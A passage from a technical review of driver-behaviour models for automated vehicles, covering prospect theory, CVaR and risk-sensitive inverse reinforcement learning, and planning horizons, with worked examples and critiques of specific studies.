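The theory is called cumulative because it weights each loss using the chance of doing at least that badly. Suppose that running a light carries a 1% chance of a $5,000 collision and a 4% chance of a $500 ticket. The collision is the worst outcome, so its weight is w(1%), or 4.0%. The ticket's weight is w(5%) − w(1%), or 7.2%, which is the weight of losing at least $500 minus the weight of losing more. Gains work the same way, starting from the best outcome.

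The 1979 theory weighted each probability separately, which could make a better gamble look worse. For example, a 5% chance of a $500 fine is worse than five separate 1% chances of fines of $496, $497, $498, $499 and $500, because the total chance of a fine is the same and none of the five fines is larger than $500. But the theory gives each 1% chance a weight of 4.0%, which adds up to about 20%, against 11.1% for the single 5% chance, so the better gamble would seem almost twice as bad. With cumulative weights, the total is 11.1% for both gambles.

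The value V of an option is the sum of its outcomes' felt values, each multiplied by its decision weight. In Tversky and Kahneman's theory, people choose the option with the highest V. Driver models usually replace expected reward with V in the exponential formula of noisy rationality. Setting α, η, λ, γ and δ to 1 reduces the model to noisy rationality, so an engineer can test whether the extra parameters improve the predictions.

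The usual values for these parameters come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. The students chose between each of 56 gambles and a series of sure amounts, and their choices were used to find the sure amount they considered as good as the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the parameters to each student separately. The medians were 0.88 for both α and η, 2.25 for λ, 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ. A simpler test also showed loss aversion. The median student would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the other outcome was a gain of at least $202.

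Driving is very different from these gambles. The students considered hypothetical sums of up to $400, with probabilities between 1% and 99%, and the weighting formula fits well only between 5% and 95%. Tversky and Kahneman warn that below that range, people may greatly overweight a small probability or ignore it altogether. The chance of a crash in a single manoeuvre is normally far below 1%. For a chance of one in a million, the formula gives a weight of about one in 14,000, but a real driver may equally treat the chance as zero.

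The students also differed in ways that don't fit a single scale from cautious to reckless. Those who were unusually cautious about probable gains were hardly more likely than others to be cautious about improbable losses. A simulator that gives each driver one level of risk tolerance leaves this out.

### A yellow light with a $500 ticket

Suppose a driver returning a rental car approaches a yellow light. If they accelerate, there is a 5% chance that the light turns red and they get a $500 ticket. If they stop, they will certainly return the car late and pay a $40 fine. Accelerating has an expected cost of $25 and stopping costs $40, so a driver who cares only about money should accelerate. A noisily rational driver is never more likely to choose the worse option, so this model cannot predict that most drivers will stop.

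With the 1992 medians, prospect theory gives

V(accelerate) = 0.1114 × (−2.25 × 500^0.88) ≈ −59.5

V(stop) = −2.25 × 40^0.88 ≈ −57.8,

so the driver stops. The margin is narrow. To this driver, a 5% chance of losing $500 is as bad as a sure fine of $41, so they would accelerate if the late fine were $45. Calculating the same figure with parts of the theory left out shows where the caution comes from:

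| What the calculation includes | Sure fine that is as bad as a 5% chance of losing $500 |
|---|---|
| True probability and plain dollars | $25 |
| Value function only | $17 |
| Probability weighting only | $56 |
| Both | $41 |

The driver stops only because they overweight the 5% chance. The value function makes stopping less attractive, since the 500th dollar of a fine hurts less than the first. Loss aversion has no effect, because λ multiplies the value of both options.

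The same parameters predict reckless behaviour when a loss is likely. A 95% chance of the $500 ticket has an expected cost of $475, but the driver treats it like a sure fine of about $416. They would therefore run the light to avoid a late fine of $450.

When every outcome is a loss, the loss-aversion coefficient λ and the rationality coefficient β affect the choice probabilities only through their product, βλ. The driver facing the $40 fine stops 84% of the time if β = 1 and λ = 2.25, and also if β = 2.25 and λ = 1. An engineer therefore can't tell whether a driver is loss-averse or just consistent by recording more choices between fines.

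Moving the reference point changes this. Suppose the driver has already accepted being late and losing the $40. Stopping is now worth zero, getting through the light is a gain of $40, and a ticket leaves them $460 worse off than they expected. The value of accelerating is 20.4 for the gain minus 55.3 for the loss, or −34.9, so the driver now favours stopping much more strongly. The late fine would have to exceed about $106, rather than $41, before they would accelerate. Because λ now multiplies only the loss, one could in principle use drivers' choices to estimate it separately from β.

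The sums of money are the same in both versions, so an engineer who sees only the payoffs can't tell which one applies. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, suggest that real drivers may accept different risks when they see themselves as gaining time than when they are trying not to be late. However, they simulated matrix games between prospect-theory "humans" and reward-maximising AI agents, used no driving data, and say they are not trying to predict behaviour.

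### What people say they would do at the light

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, asked 30 people online about a traffic light like this one. They wanted to help an automated car waiting to turn left predict whether an oncoming driver will stop. Participants read that they were returning a rental car and would be fined $500 for running a red light, and that they would also be fined for returning the car late.

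The researchers varied the chance of a red light (5% or 95%), the time participants had to answer (eight seconds or as long as they liked) and how the questions presented the risk. Some questions gave only "some probability" of a red light, some gave the exact figure, and others gave the outcomes for earlier cars, such as 19 red lights for 380 cars that had accelerated.

Most people chose to stop in every condition. Stopping was the better choice when the light usually turned red, but the worse one under the assumed payoffs when it rarely did. In separate questions where one option was far better than the other, participants chose it 93% of the time, so they were not ignoring the payoffs.

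Kwon and colleagues fitted noisy rationality and prospect theory to the answers. They scored each model by the logarithm of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predicted and actual shares of people stopping, so lower scores are better. Prospect theory averaged −5.7 and noisy rationality −3.3. For comparison, a model that predicts an even split scores about −5.7 if 54% of people stop and about −3.3 if 63.5% do. Prospect theory was more accurate when the light rarely turned red, but the two models were about equally accurate when it usually did.

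This is good evidence that noisy rationality fails with these payoffs, but much weaker evidence for prospect theory. The prospect-theory model has six parameters and noisy rationality has one, while each condition yields only one number, the share of people who stopped. Kwon and colleagues appear to have scored the models on the same answers they used for fitting, and to have fitted separate parameters for the 5% and 95% lights. The weighting curve is supposed to cover both small and large probabilities, so a stricter test would have used one set of parameters for both lights.

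In a follow-up simulation, Kwon and colleagues created groups of hypothetical drivers who mostly ran a light that turned red 95% of the time, and prospect theory fitted them well too. Because the theory can fit a majority that runs the light as well as one that stops, fitting either one is only weak evidence for it.

The reported significance tests don't settle the matter either. Kwon and colleagues drew 30 sets of plausible parameters for each model, and the tests seem to treat these sets, rather than the participants, as the independent observations. A later experiment in the same paper had 50 participants, but its test has the degrees of freedom for 30 observations. If the tests do treat the parameter sets as observations, the tiny p-values mostly mean that the fitted models differ, which is little evidence of whether another 30 drivers would answer the same way.

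There is also a simple explanation that doesn't involve bias. The assumed payoffs include a ticket and a late fine but no danger. With a $40 late fine, stopping becomes the better choice once running a red light costs the driver more than $300 on top of the ticket, because a 5% chance of losing $800 is an expected loss of $40. Many people would presumably pay more than $300 to avoid driving through a red light into crossing traffic. An engineer who left safety out of the reward would then mistake an ordinary preference for a distortion of probability. Participants also only answered questions, so they didn't have to judge a real gap or feel pressure from a car behind them.

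In this survey, noisy rationality fails in a way that is inconvenient for an automated car rather than dangerous. If the car predicts that the oncoming driver will accelerate when most would stop, it waits longer than necessary. It would be dangerous to predict that a driver will stop when that driver then accelerates, but the survey found no condition in which most people ran the light.

Two further experiments in the paper help in judging the model, though they don't involve driving. In one, 17 people moved through two mazes under a two-minute limit, and Kwon and colleagues fitted each person's parameters on one maze and tested them on the other. Prospect theory predicted the new choices better. Twelve of the 17 tried for a 5% chance of 25 points instead of a sure 2, and 15 gave up a higher average reward to avoid a 5% chance of losing 10. The 1992 median parameters predict both majority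 choices without any fitting, so this experiment is better evidence for the theory than the yellow-light result.

In the other, people could build a stable tower of cups for 20 points or an unstable one that was worth 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time. The unstable tower earns 21 points on average, almost the same as the stable one, and a large majority of the 50 online participants chose the stable tower. Noisy rationality scored −1.3, the score a 50/50 prediction would get if 85% of people had chosen the stable tower. Prospect theory reached −8.7, but only with refitted parameters. With the 1992 median parameters, the unstable tower is worth 15.7 and the stable one 14.0, so the theory would have predicted that most people would choose the unstable tower.

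A robot arm then used each model to predict which cup its human partner would take. When the arm used prospect theory, ten people finished their towers faster and the arm travelled a shorter distance, because it got in their way less often. Any other model that predicted people would choose the stable tower would have had the same advantage.

### Merging at a roundabout

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, applied the theory to recorded driving. They used 67 encounters from one entrance to a roundabout with no stop sign, where a driver waiting to merge either went in front of a car already on the roundabout or let it pass. Going first is a gamble because the merging driver has to brake if the other car doesn't yield, while letting the other car pass has a certain outcome.

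Fitting reward weights, probabilities and biases all at once would be difficult, so Sun and colleagues worked in three stages:

1. They applied maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to recordings in which the driver had no such decision to make. This gave weights for speed, acceleration, jerk and safety.
2. They used those weights to score the best available trajectory in each of three cases: merging while the other car yields (u₁), merging but having to brake (u₂), and waiting (u₃). They estimated the probability p that the other car would yield from the difference between the two cars' times to the point where their paths cross.
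3. They found the α and γ that best explained who merged and who waited.

In standard form, the values in the last stage are

V(merge) = w(p)·u₁^α + (1 − w(p))·u₂^α, and V(wait) = u₃^α.

The printed equation for merging swaps the two weights, so merging would become less attractive as the other driver became more likely to yield. This may only be a misprint, but if the code has the same swap, the fitted γ would not have its usual meaning.

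The fitted values were α = 0.98 and γ = 0.67. Because α is so close to 1, the value function is almost a straight line, and nearly all of the departure from noisy rationality comes from how drivers weight probabilities. At this γ, a driver treats a 90% chance that the other car will yield as 76%, and a 10% chance as 17%.

Suppose a driver gets 10 points for merging freely, 2 for merging and having to brake, and 8.5 for waiting. If the other car has a 90% chance of yielding, merging averages 9.2 points and is the better choice. With the fitted parameters, however, merging has a value of 7.8 and waiting 8.2, so the driver will probably wait. Now suppose the chance of yielding is only 10% and waiting is worth 3 points. Waiting is now better, because merging averages 2.8 points, but the fitted values are 3.3 for merging and 2.9 for waiting, so the driver will probably merge. The same value of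 γ therefore makes a driver too timid when the other car is likely to yield and too bold when it is unlikely to.

Sun and colleagues set the reference point at zero and treat every outcome as a gain, even being forced to brake, so λ never appears in their model. In the yellow-light survey, every payoff was a fine or no fine, so λ could not be separated from β. Neither study therefore measured drivers' loss aversion, the best-known part of the theory.

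The model predicted 95.45% of decisions correctly, and a rule based only on the times to the crossing point predicted 81.82%. These percentages match 21 and 18 correct out of 22, so the test set may have had only 22 decisions, with the model getting three more right than the rule. Sun and colleagues don't say how they divided the data between fitting and testing for the prospect-theory model.

The accuracy of their neural network depended heavily on how they divided the data. They cut the 67 encounters into 2,680 overlapping one-second frames. The network was right 97% of the time when they shuffled the frames, so that parts of the same encounter could fall in both the training and test sets, but only 65% of the time when they kept whole encounters together. If the prospect-theory model was tested on encounters used to fit it, its 95% should be compared with the network's 97%. The model had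 only two numbers to fit in the last stage, so it had much less room to memorise encounters than the network did, but overlap between training and test data could still have inflated its score.

The more important omission is the prospect-theory model with α and γ both set to 1, which would be a noisily rational model with the same learned reward and the same estimate of whether the other car will yield. The time-to-crossing rule is not a substitute, because it has no learned reward. The prospect-theory model already uses the rule's formula to estimate p, so its improvement over the rule could come entirely from the learned reward rather than from modelling drivers' biases.

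Even a clear improvement over α = γ = 1 would leave two explanations for γ. If the merging driver is three seconds further from the crossing point than the other car, the formula gives that car a 4.7% chance of yielding, and the fitted weighting function raises this to about 11%. Perhaps drivers exaggerate small chances, or perhaps other cars at this roundabout yield 11% of the time in such cases and drivers know this from experience. To find out which, an engineer would have to measure how often cars yield instead of assuming a formula.

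### Following another car, and more recent work

Most of the evidence from recorded driving concerns car-following, where a driver continually chooses how hard to accelerate behind another vehicle. Going faster saves time but raises the chance of running into the car in front. In *From behavioral psychology to acceleration modeling*, Hamdar, Mahmassani and Treiber (2015) modelled drivers with a prospect-theory value function and fitted the model to trajectories from NGSIM, a US government collection of filmed traffic. In simulation, the model reproduced traffic breaking down into congestion.

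*A behavioral microeconomic foundation for car-following models* (Hamdar, Dixit and colleagues, 2020) later compared prospect theory with expected utility, the standard account in economics, in which people weight the value of each outcome by its true probability. The study used 1,000 sets of individual trajectories to fit and check three versions of one model. One version had a prospect-theory value function. The other two had different forms of constant relative risk aversion, a common economic assumption that people's caution depends on the proportion of their wealth at stake rather than the amount. All three gave acceptable errors in the predicted distance between cars, and the prospect-theory version fitted best.

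This comparison is closer than the roundabout study to what an engineer needs, because the rival models also describe drivers who weigh risks. However, the three versions differ in the shape of the utility function, so the result supports treating gains and losses differently more than it supports weighting small probabilities. A curve with separate branches for gains and losses is also more flexible than the simpler risk-aversion curve, which may explain part of the better fit. In simulation, one of the two risk-aversion models also produced the waves of slow traffic seen on real roads, so realistic traffic is not unique to prospect theory.

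More recent work has extended the theory's uses more than it has tested it on the road. In a 2026 survey, Rahmani and colleagues describe prospect-balancing theory, which treats a driver's speed as a compromise between arriving sooner and avoiding a collision, with distorted probabilities favouring caution. They value such models because a test engineer can create cautious or aggressive drivers by changing psychologically meaningful parameters, but they warn that these parameters are hard to estimate from driving data.

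One way round this difficulty is to ask people directly about gains and losses. *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025) describes a questionnaire about a self-driving car that can ask the person to take over. People imagined accepting or rejecting the car's suggestions, including its choice of route, and gave a number for what they would gain or lose, with losses negative. The instructions were to assume that the car recognises its surroundings very accurately in every task, so the answers show how people value outcomes rather than how they weigh small risks.

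Other researchers use language models in place of people. *Reproducing human biases in route choice using large language models* (2026) does this for route choice. Researchers have estimated prospect-theory parameters in this area for years, in one case from 160 records of rail and car journeys around Washington. Simulating travellers is much cheaper than surveying them, but language models have probably been trained on a great deal of text about prospect theory, so they might reproduce the textbook biases whether or not drivers have them.

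None of these models specifies how a driver weighs a series of risks. Rahmani and colleagues note that prospect-theory driver models are limited to single decisions. Suppose the driver from the yellow-light example meets 20 such lights on one trip, each with a 5% chance of a $500 ticket and a $40 cost for stopping. If they judge each light separately, they stop every time and pay $800. If they use the same parameters but consider the whole trip at once, running all 20 lights is as bad as a sure loss of about $480, so they never stop. Minimizing expected cost would lead to the same choice either way, because the expected cost of 20 lights is 20 times that of one.

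The step-by-step method for finding the best plan no longer works, because the weight of an outcome depends on its rank among all possible outcomes. Carrying forward an average from each step is therefore not enough. Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a computer has to estimate the entire distribution of total rewards, and that the best plan may involve choosing at random. They provide algorithms that estimate the distribution by sampling.

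Other methods infer a person's attitude to risk from a sequence of their choices. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) adjusts the parameters of a value function shaped like the one in prospect theory until the predicted choices match the observed ones. The paper tests this method on a gridworld and on a ride-sharing passenger whose decision problem was based on real data but whose choices were made by simulated agents. To apply any such method to a real driver, an engineer would still have to know whether that driver weighs gains and losses at each traffic light or over the whole trip.

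## How can a driver's caution about the worst case be learned?

Some drivers seem to choose based on how badly things could go rather than how they turn out on average. Finance and operations research describe this caution with a risk measure, a rule that turns an uncertain cost into a single number. This literature counts costs instead of rewards, so the person picks the option with the lowest number. The expected cost is one risk measure, and the worst possible cost is another.

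### Averaging over the worst cases

Suppose a driver is behind an erratic car. Following closely carries a penalty of 2 with probability 0.9, but 20 with probability 0.1, because the car ahead may brake hard. Hanging back always carries a penalty of 5. The average penalty for following closely is 3.8, so a risk-neutral driver, who considers only averages, follows closely.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost over the worst fraction α of cases. (This α is unrelated to the exponent in prospect theory.) If α is 20%, half of those worst cases cost 20 and the other half cost 2, so following closely has a CVaR of 11. Hanging back costs 5, so a driver who judges by the worst 20% hangs back. The two drivers choose differently even though they agree on every cost and probability.

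At α = 1, CVaR is the expected cost, and as α shrinks it approaches the worst case. Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, give a formula that works even when the cut-off splits a group of equal costs, as it does here:

CVaR(Z) = min over r of [r + E[max(Z − r, 0)]/α].

Z is the uncertain cost and E is the expected value. In the example, the best r is 2 for any α above 0.1, which gives 2 + 1.8/α. A driver therefore hangs back if their α is below 0.6.

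CVaR is a coherent risk measure, meaning that it obeys four axioms:

- **Monotonicity:** if one option never costs more than another, whatever the leader does, its risk is no higher.
- **Translation invariance:** adding a certain cost of 3, such as a toll, raises the risk by exactly 3.
- **Positive homogeneity:** doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- **Subadditivity:** the risk of two uncertain costs together is no more than the sum of their separate risks.

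### Acting on the worst plausible odds

A result called the representation theorem gives these measures a simple interpretation. Every coherent risk measure has the form

ρ(Z) = max over q in P of E_q[Z],

where P is a set of probability distributions and E_q is the expected cost under one of them. A cautious driver acts as if they had a set of odds they took seriously and judged each option by whichever member of the set was worst for it. If the set contains only the true odds, the driver is risk-neutral. If it contains every possible distribution, the driver considers only the worst outcome.

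*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) gives the set for CVaR, in which each outcome's probability can be up to 1/α times its true value. With α at 20%, the chance that the leader brakes can be anything from 0 to 50%. At 50%, the expected cost of following closely is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 20 = 11, the same as before.

Learning a driver's caution then means estimating the set. If the driver follows closely when they could have hung back at a cost of 5, the set can't include any chance of braking above one in six, because hanging back would then have been better in the worst case. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) turns this reasoning into an algorithm for single decisions with known costs. The algorithm starts with every possible distribution and removes those that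 each observed action rules out. In a simulation with three possible outcomes, the estimate closely matched the true set after about 20 observations.

### Known odds and unknown odds

Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion can produce the same set. A driver who knows that the leader brakes 10% of the time and still dislikes the gamble is risk-averse. A driver who doesn't know the odds and guards against bad ones is ambiguity-averse. *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (2015) describes ambiguity aversion roughly as a preference for known risks over unknown ones.

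Daniel Ellsberg gave the classic example in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix. If a red ball pays $10, most people prefer to draw from the first urn. If a black ball pays instead, they still prefer the first urn. No single belief about the second urn explains both choices, because preferring the first urn when red pays implies that the second has fewer than 50 red balls, and preferring it when black pays implies that the second has more. The choices can be explained by a set of beliefs, with each bet judged by the worst of them. Someone who considers anything from 40 to 60 red balls possible will then value the second urn at $4 whichever colour pays, and the first at $5.

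Recordings of driving may not be enough to tell the two attitudes apart. A driver who knows the chance is 10% and judges by the worst 20% of cases behaves exactly like one who believes only that the chance is between 0 and 50%. The difference matters if the car can show the driver the true odds, since that should reassure the second driver but not the first.

Laboratory evidence suggests that ambiguity aversion is neither strong nor universal. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed the choices of 154 people who divided money among three assets, one with a known chance of paying and two with unknown chances. On average, people gave the worse of the two uncertain payoffs only slightly more weight than the better one. An ambiguity model was the better fit for 43% of people, and a model with a single set of probabilities was the better fit for 45%. *An Ellsberg paradox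 for ambiguity aversion* (2022) reports that people made Ellsberg's choice just as often in a version of the task where the standard ambiguity models can't explain it, so the explanation those models give for the choice may be wrong.

Losses are even harder for a worst-case model of driving to account for, and they are most of what a driver worries about. *Representing Attitudes Towards Ambiguity in Hilbert Space* (2019) describes two investment experiments in which 59% and 65% of participants preferred the ambiguous option when they faced a loss.

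### Following an erratic leader

Singh and colleagues tested their approach on ten people in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person followed a car that started a new manoeuvre every 1.5 seconds. It braked, accelerated or did nothing with probability 0.3 each, and changed lanes with probability 0.1. Participants knew the four manoeuvres and that the car would not react to their driving, but nobody told them the probabilities. They had to follow as closely as possible without colliding. After a minute of practice, they drove for a minute to provide training data and another to provide test data.

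The cutting algorithm doesn't work well here, because the engineer sees how the driver responds to the manoeuvre that happens but not what they had planned for the other three. Singh and colleagues used maximum likelihood instead. They reduced each driver's options to 15 typical sequences of steering and acceleration, each 1.5 seconds long, and gave sequence u a probability proportional to

exp(−βτ(u)),

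where τ(u) is its risk-adjusted cost. This is noisy rationality with a worst-case cost in place of the expected one.

The simulated driver looks two manoeuvres ahead, taking the worst-case cost of the second, adding it to the cost of the first, and then taking the worst case of the total. Caution therefore compounds across the two manoeuvres. If a driver's upper limit for the chance of braking is 50%, and braking is the worst outcome both times, the driver treats the chance of braking twice in a row as 25%, although the true figure is 9%.

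The fitted parameters were six weights and the set of odds. The weights were for being too close, falling behind, differing in speed, jerk, sideways distance from the leader and leaving the road. The set of odds consisted of an upper and a lower limit on the probability of each manoeuvre.

For all ten people, the risk-sensitive model predicted following distance better than a risk-neutral model that used the true probabilities. The improvement ranged from 2.6% to 22% and averaged 10.6%. The risk-sensitive model also predicted relative speed better for nine of the ten. Sideways position mattered less, since most of the danger came from the leader speeding up and slowing down.

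The 22% improvement came from a driver who stayed about six car lengths back and acted as if the probability of braking were between 0.5 and 0.85, when it was 0.3. When the gap once fell below four car lengths, the risk-sensitive model gave a probability of about 0.89 that the driver would brake, and the driver did. The risk-neutral model gave more probability to actions that would have closed the gap further. The risk-neutral model predicted better at four other moments, but the cars were then five or six lengths apart, so the errors mattered little. Singh and colleagues attribute the risk-sensitive model's errors at those moments to overfitting and too little training data.

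A driver who knew the true odds and judged by CVaR would have a set that included 0.3, so caution alone would not give this driver a lower limit of 0.5. This driver may have believed that the leader braked more often than it did. The lower limit is also hard to estimate, because it affects the worst case only when the leader's braking would be good for the driver.

A second driver had almost the opposite set, with braking very unlikely and a wide range of probabilities for acceleration. Prediction of this driver's following distance improved by 13.3%. Singh and colleagues explain the driver's early braking by uncertainty about whether the leader would accelerate. This explanation is hard to follow, because a driver who worries that the leader will pull away has a reason to speed up. The fitted odds may be compensating for something missing from the features. The 2.6% improvement was for a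 driver who stayed about three car lengths back and whose set showed no marked bias, so the two models should have performed about equally.

The experiment is small, and all participants saw the same sequences of manoeuvres, so the results may partly depend on those sequences. The researchers also chose the features by hand. The leader never reacts, so the experiment leaves out much of real driving, where following someone closely may make them brake or move over.

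### Could a different reward explain the caution?

Singh and colleagues argue that changing the reward alone cannot reproduce such behaviour. Their evidence is the weights that each model learned for the features that dominate following distance:

| Penalty | Cautious driver, risk-sensitive | Cautious driver, risk-neutral | Second driver, risk-sensitive | Second driver, risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
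| Too close | 0.092 | 0.047 | 0.075 | 0.188 |
| Falling behind | 0.517 | 0.559 | 0.635 | 0.231 |
| Speed difference | 0.099 | 0.105 | 0.186 | 0.317 |
| Jerk | 0.235 | 0.233 | 0.056 | 0.062 |

They call the cautious driver's weights "extremely similar" in the two models and conclude that the better predictions came from the risk measure. However, the weight on being too close, the feature most directly related to a collision, is about twice as large in the risk-sensitive model. For the second driver, both the weights and the treatment of risk changed, so the table can't show how much each contributed.

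The results do support the narrower claim that, with these features and the true probabilities, the best weights the fitting found predicted less well than the risk-sensitive model. But no choice of weights on these features can represent a driver who is simply most comfortable 25 metres back. The penalty for being too close applies only below 2.5 metres, when the cars are almost touching, and any larger gap counts as falling behind.

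The risk-neutral model also had to use probabilities that the participants never learned. A risk-neutral driver who believed that the leader braked 60% of the time would keep a longer distance too. Comparing the results with a model that has one fitted distribution instead of a set would show how much of the improvement came from caution and how much from mistaken beliefs, but that comparison is missing.

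In simple cases, a different reward reproduces caution exactly. Take the driver who judges by the worst 20% of cases, and let p be the chance that the leader brakes. As long as p is no more than 20%, following closely has a CVaR of 2 + 90p. A risk-neutral driver who assigns a collision a cost of 92 instead of 20 has the same expected cost, 2 + 90p, so the two drivers make the same choices until p exceeds 20%. At p = 50%, following closely has a cost of 20 for the cautious driver and 47 for the risk-neutral one, so only the risk-neutral driver would accept a certain cost of 25 to avoid it. Serious crashes in ordinary driving are far rarer than one in five, so everyday recordings may never include situations where the two would choose differently.

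A richer reward can also capture some of the caution seen on real roads. Samavi, Shkurti and Schoellig (2023), in *Does Unpredictability Influence Driving Behavior?*, fitted maximum-entropy models to recorded lane changes in the United States and Germany. They increased the penalty for being near another car when a standard prediction program had just mispredicted that car's path. This reduced the average error on lane changes held back for testing by 1% to 14% across seven sets of recordings. However, each set had only 8 to 40 lane changes, and the errors varied widely within sets. The improvement may arise because drivers dislike being near erratic cars, or because they are preparing for a wider range of things those cars could do.

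### Choosing situations that reveal caution

An engineer who can choose the situations can separate these explanations more easily. Cheng and colleagues consider a questioner who sets the probabilities of different outcomes and observes which option the person picks. If the person's true combination of costs and risk measure is on a finite list of candidates, then under some technical conditions, random questions will eventually identify it. In simulations, questions chosen to distinguish between the remaining candidates identified it much faster. The method is intended for automated financial advice, where asking about a 50% chance of disaster is harmless. Applying it to driving would require a simulator or a questionnaire.

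*Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to the car in front. Many observations are redundant because earlier ones have already ruled out the same odds. Before each manoeuvre, the algorithm simulates possible responses from the driver behind and works out which side of the set each response would trim. It then favours the manoeuvre most likely to trim a side it has not yet explored. With six randomly generated simulated experts, this made learning faster and more consistent.

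Their test with people is much weaker. Participants followed a car in a simulator, but the lead car's manoeuvres were drawn at random with fixed probabilities, and Chen and colleagues checked only afterwards how the algorithm would have chosen them. In the example they report, one driver's inferred set depended largely on about four seconds in which the driver kept up a high speed while closing in on the lead car. The lead car's manoeuvre was to accelerate, which the algorithm would have chosen with probability 0.42, only slightly more than the 0.38 for keeping a steady speed.

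Chen and colleagues did not run separate sessions with and without the algorithm, because people tend to change their driving between sessions to "do better". The researchers also assume that the set stays fixed, although a driver who sees the leader brake repeatedly will presumably revise the odds. On a real road, braking to study the driver behind would create the danger being studied.

### Caution built into the car

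Much of the recent work gives the car a level of caution rather than inferring one from people. *RiSE-Drive* (2026) describes a planner that ranks possible paths partly by their average score in the worst predicted cases. In *When to Probe and When to Act* (2026), a car at a junction tests whether a human driver is cooperative or aggressive, and adjusts a CVaR-based safety margin according to its uncertainty about which. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2025) infers a distribution of rewards from demonstrations, but still sets the risk measure in advance, usually CVaR at 5%.

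*Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control for Interaction-Aware Planning* (2025) reports that the car's behaviour is highly sensitive to the risk parameter, so a designer's guess at its value can have large consequences. *Reducing Warning Errors in Driver Support with Personalized Risk Maps* (2024) instead estimates a risk factor for each driver by comparing their behaviour with that of a defensive model and a confident model. The method recovered the known factors of defensive, normal and confident drivers in test scenarios, but it can estimate a driver's factor only while another vehicle is interacting with them.

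### Optimism and a taste for risk

Chen and colleagues call the driver who kept closing in "risk-seeking", but a coherent risk measure can't represent a taste for risk. It can represent optimism by leaving the bad odds out of its set, which is what they inferred. Someone who enjoyed uncertainty itself would choose Ellsberg's second urn whichever colour paid. The measure could explain that choice only if every mix in its set had more than 50 red balls and more than 50 black ones, which is impossible in an urn of 100.

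Probability weighting can make a driver risk-seeking. In the yellow-light example, the prospect-theory driver ran a light with a 95% chance of a $500 ticket to avoid a $450 late fine. A worst-case driver considers a set of possible ticket probabilities. If that set includes the true 95%, the driver's worst-case expected loss from running the light is at least $475, which is more than the late fine, so the driver stops.

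Entropic risk, an older measure that is not coherent, covers both attitudes with one number θ:

(1/θ) log E[exp(θZ)].

In the first example, following closely is as bad as a guaranteed cost of 6.1 when θ = 0.1 and 2.9 when θ = −0.1. Singh and colleagues object that in measures of this kind, slight caution about moderate costs implies extreme caution about large ones. If every cost is ten times as large, the driver with θ = 0.1 treats following closely as a guaranteed cost of 177, close to the worst case of 200. For the driver who judges by the worst 20%, the CVaR rises only in proportion, from 11 to 110.

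*Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers* (Chandra, Wang and colleagues, 2022) estimates θ from how much a person speeds, overtakes and weaves. Of 27 people shown an aggressive and a conservative simulated driver, 26 identified the aggressive one. This confirms that θ changes how the driving looks. It doesn't confirm that θ measures an attitude to risk, because a driver who simply enjoys speed would also get a risk-seeking score.

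Unlike probability weighting, a set of odds can single out a particular event. Braking, accelerating and doing nothing were equally likely in the simulator, so a weighting curve can distinguish them only by how bad their outcomes are. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, a 30% chance of the worst outcome has a weight of about 33%, far below the cautious driver's 50% to 85%. The curve also needs a starting probability, which a driver following a stranger may not have. With a set of odds, the driver can apply the same set at every manoeuvre, which allows the step-by-step planning that cumulative prospect theory rules out.

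## What changes if a driver plans only a few seconds ahead or settles for good enough?

Loss aversion and caution change how a driver values outcomes. But the driver also has to predict those outcomes, often with only a second or two to do it. Drivers can save effort by looking only a short way ahead, by doing what they usually do, or by changing nothing while the situation seems safe enough.

### Planning only a few seconds ahead

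A driver with a planning horizon of h seconds picks the trajectory with the highest reward over those seconds:

R_h(ξ) = Σ w·φ(ξ, t), for t = 1 to h,

where φ(ξ, t) is the list of feature values during second t. Whatever happens after h counts for nothing. As in Chan and colleagues' merging simulation, the driver replans after each action. To allow for random error, an engineer puts R_h into the exponential formula in place of R.

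Suppose that overtaking the lorry, compared with staying behind it, costs 2 points in each of the first three seconds, because the driver has to accelerate hard and pull out close to another car. After that, the extra speed earns 1 point per second. With β = 1, the choice depends heavily on h:

| Planning horizon | Advantage of overtaking | Probability of overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | −6 | 0.2% |
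| 6 seconds | −3 | 5% |
| 9 seconds | 0 | 50% |
| 12 seconds | +3 | 95% |

A longer horizon doesn't always favour overtaking, so a short one can make a driver look timid in some situations and reckless in others. Suppose the driver's exit comes up after 15 seconds, and overtaking would mean braking hard to reach it, which loses 10 points. A driver who looks 12 seconds ahead still overtakes, but one who looks 20 seconds ahead expects overtaking to total −4 points and stays behind.

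An engineer has to fit h together with the weights, because a change in either can explain the same behaviour. A driver who stays behind the lorry may have a six-second horizon, or may look 12 seconds ahead and care half as much about speed. To tell these explanations apart, the engineer needs situations where the benefits arrive at different times. If passing a cyclist immediately loses a driver 3 points and allows extra speed for only the next four seconds, the short-sighted driver gains a point overall by passing and the other driver loses one. One way to fit both is to find the best weights for each of several horizons, then keep the combination that makes the same recorded actions most probable.

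### A horizon learned from one driver

Many driver models already ignore anything more than a few seconds ahead. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) examines models based on inverse reinforcement learning and describes a finite horizon as part of them. Engineers usually fix the length of this horizon in advance. In *Inverse Resource Rational Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Model*, Ozkan and Ma (2022) instead try to learn the length and let it change during a drive.

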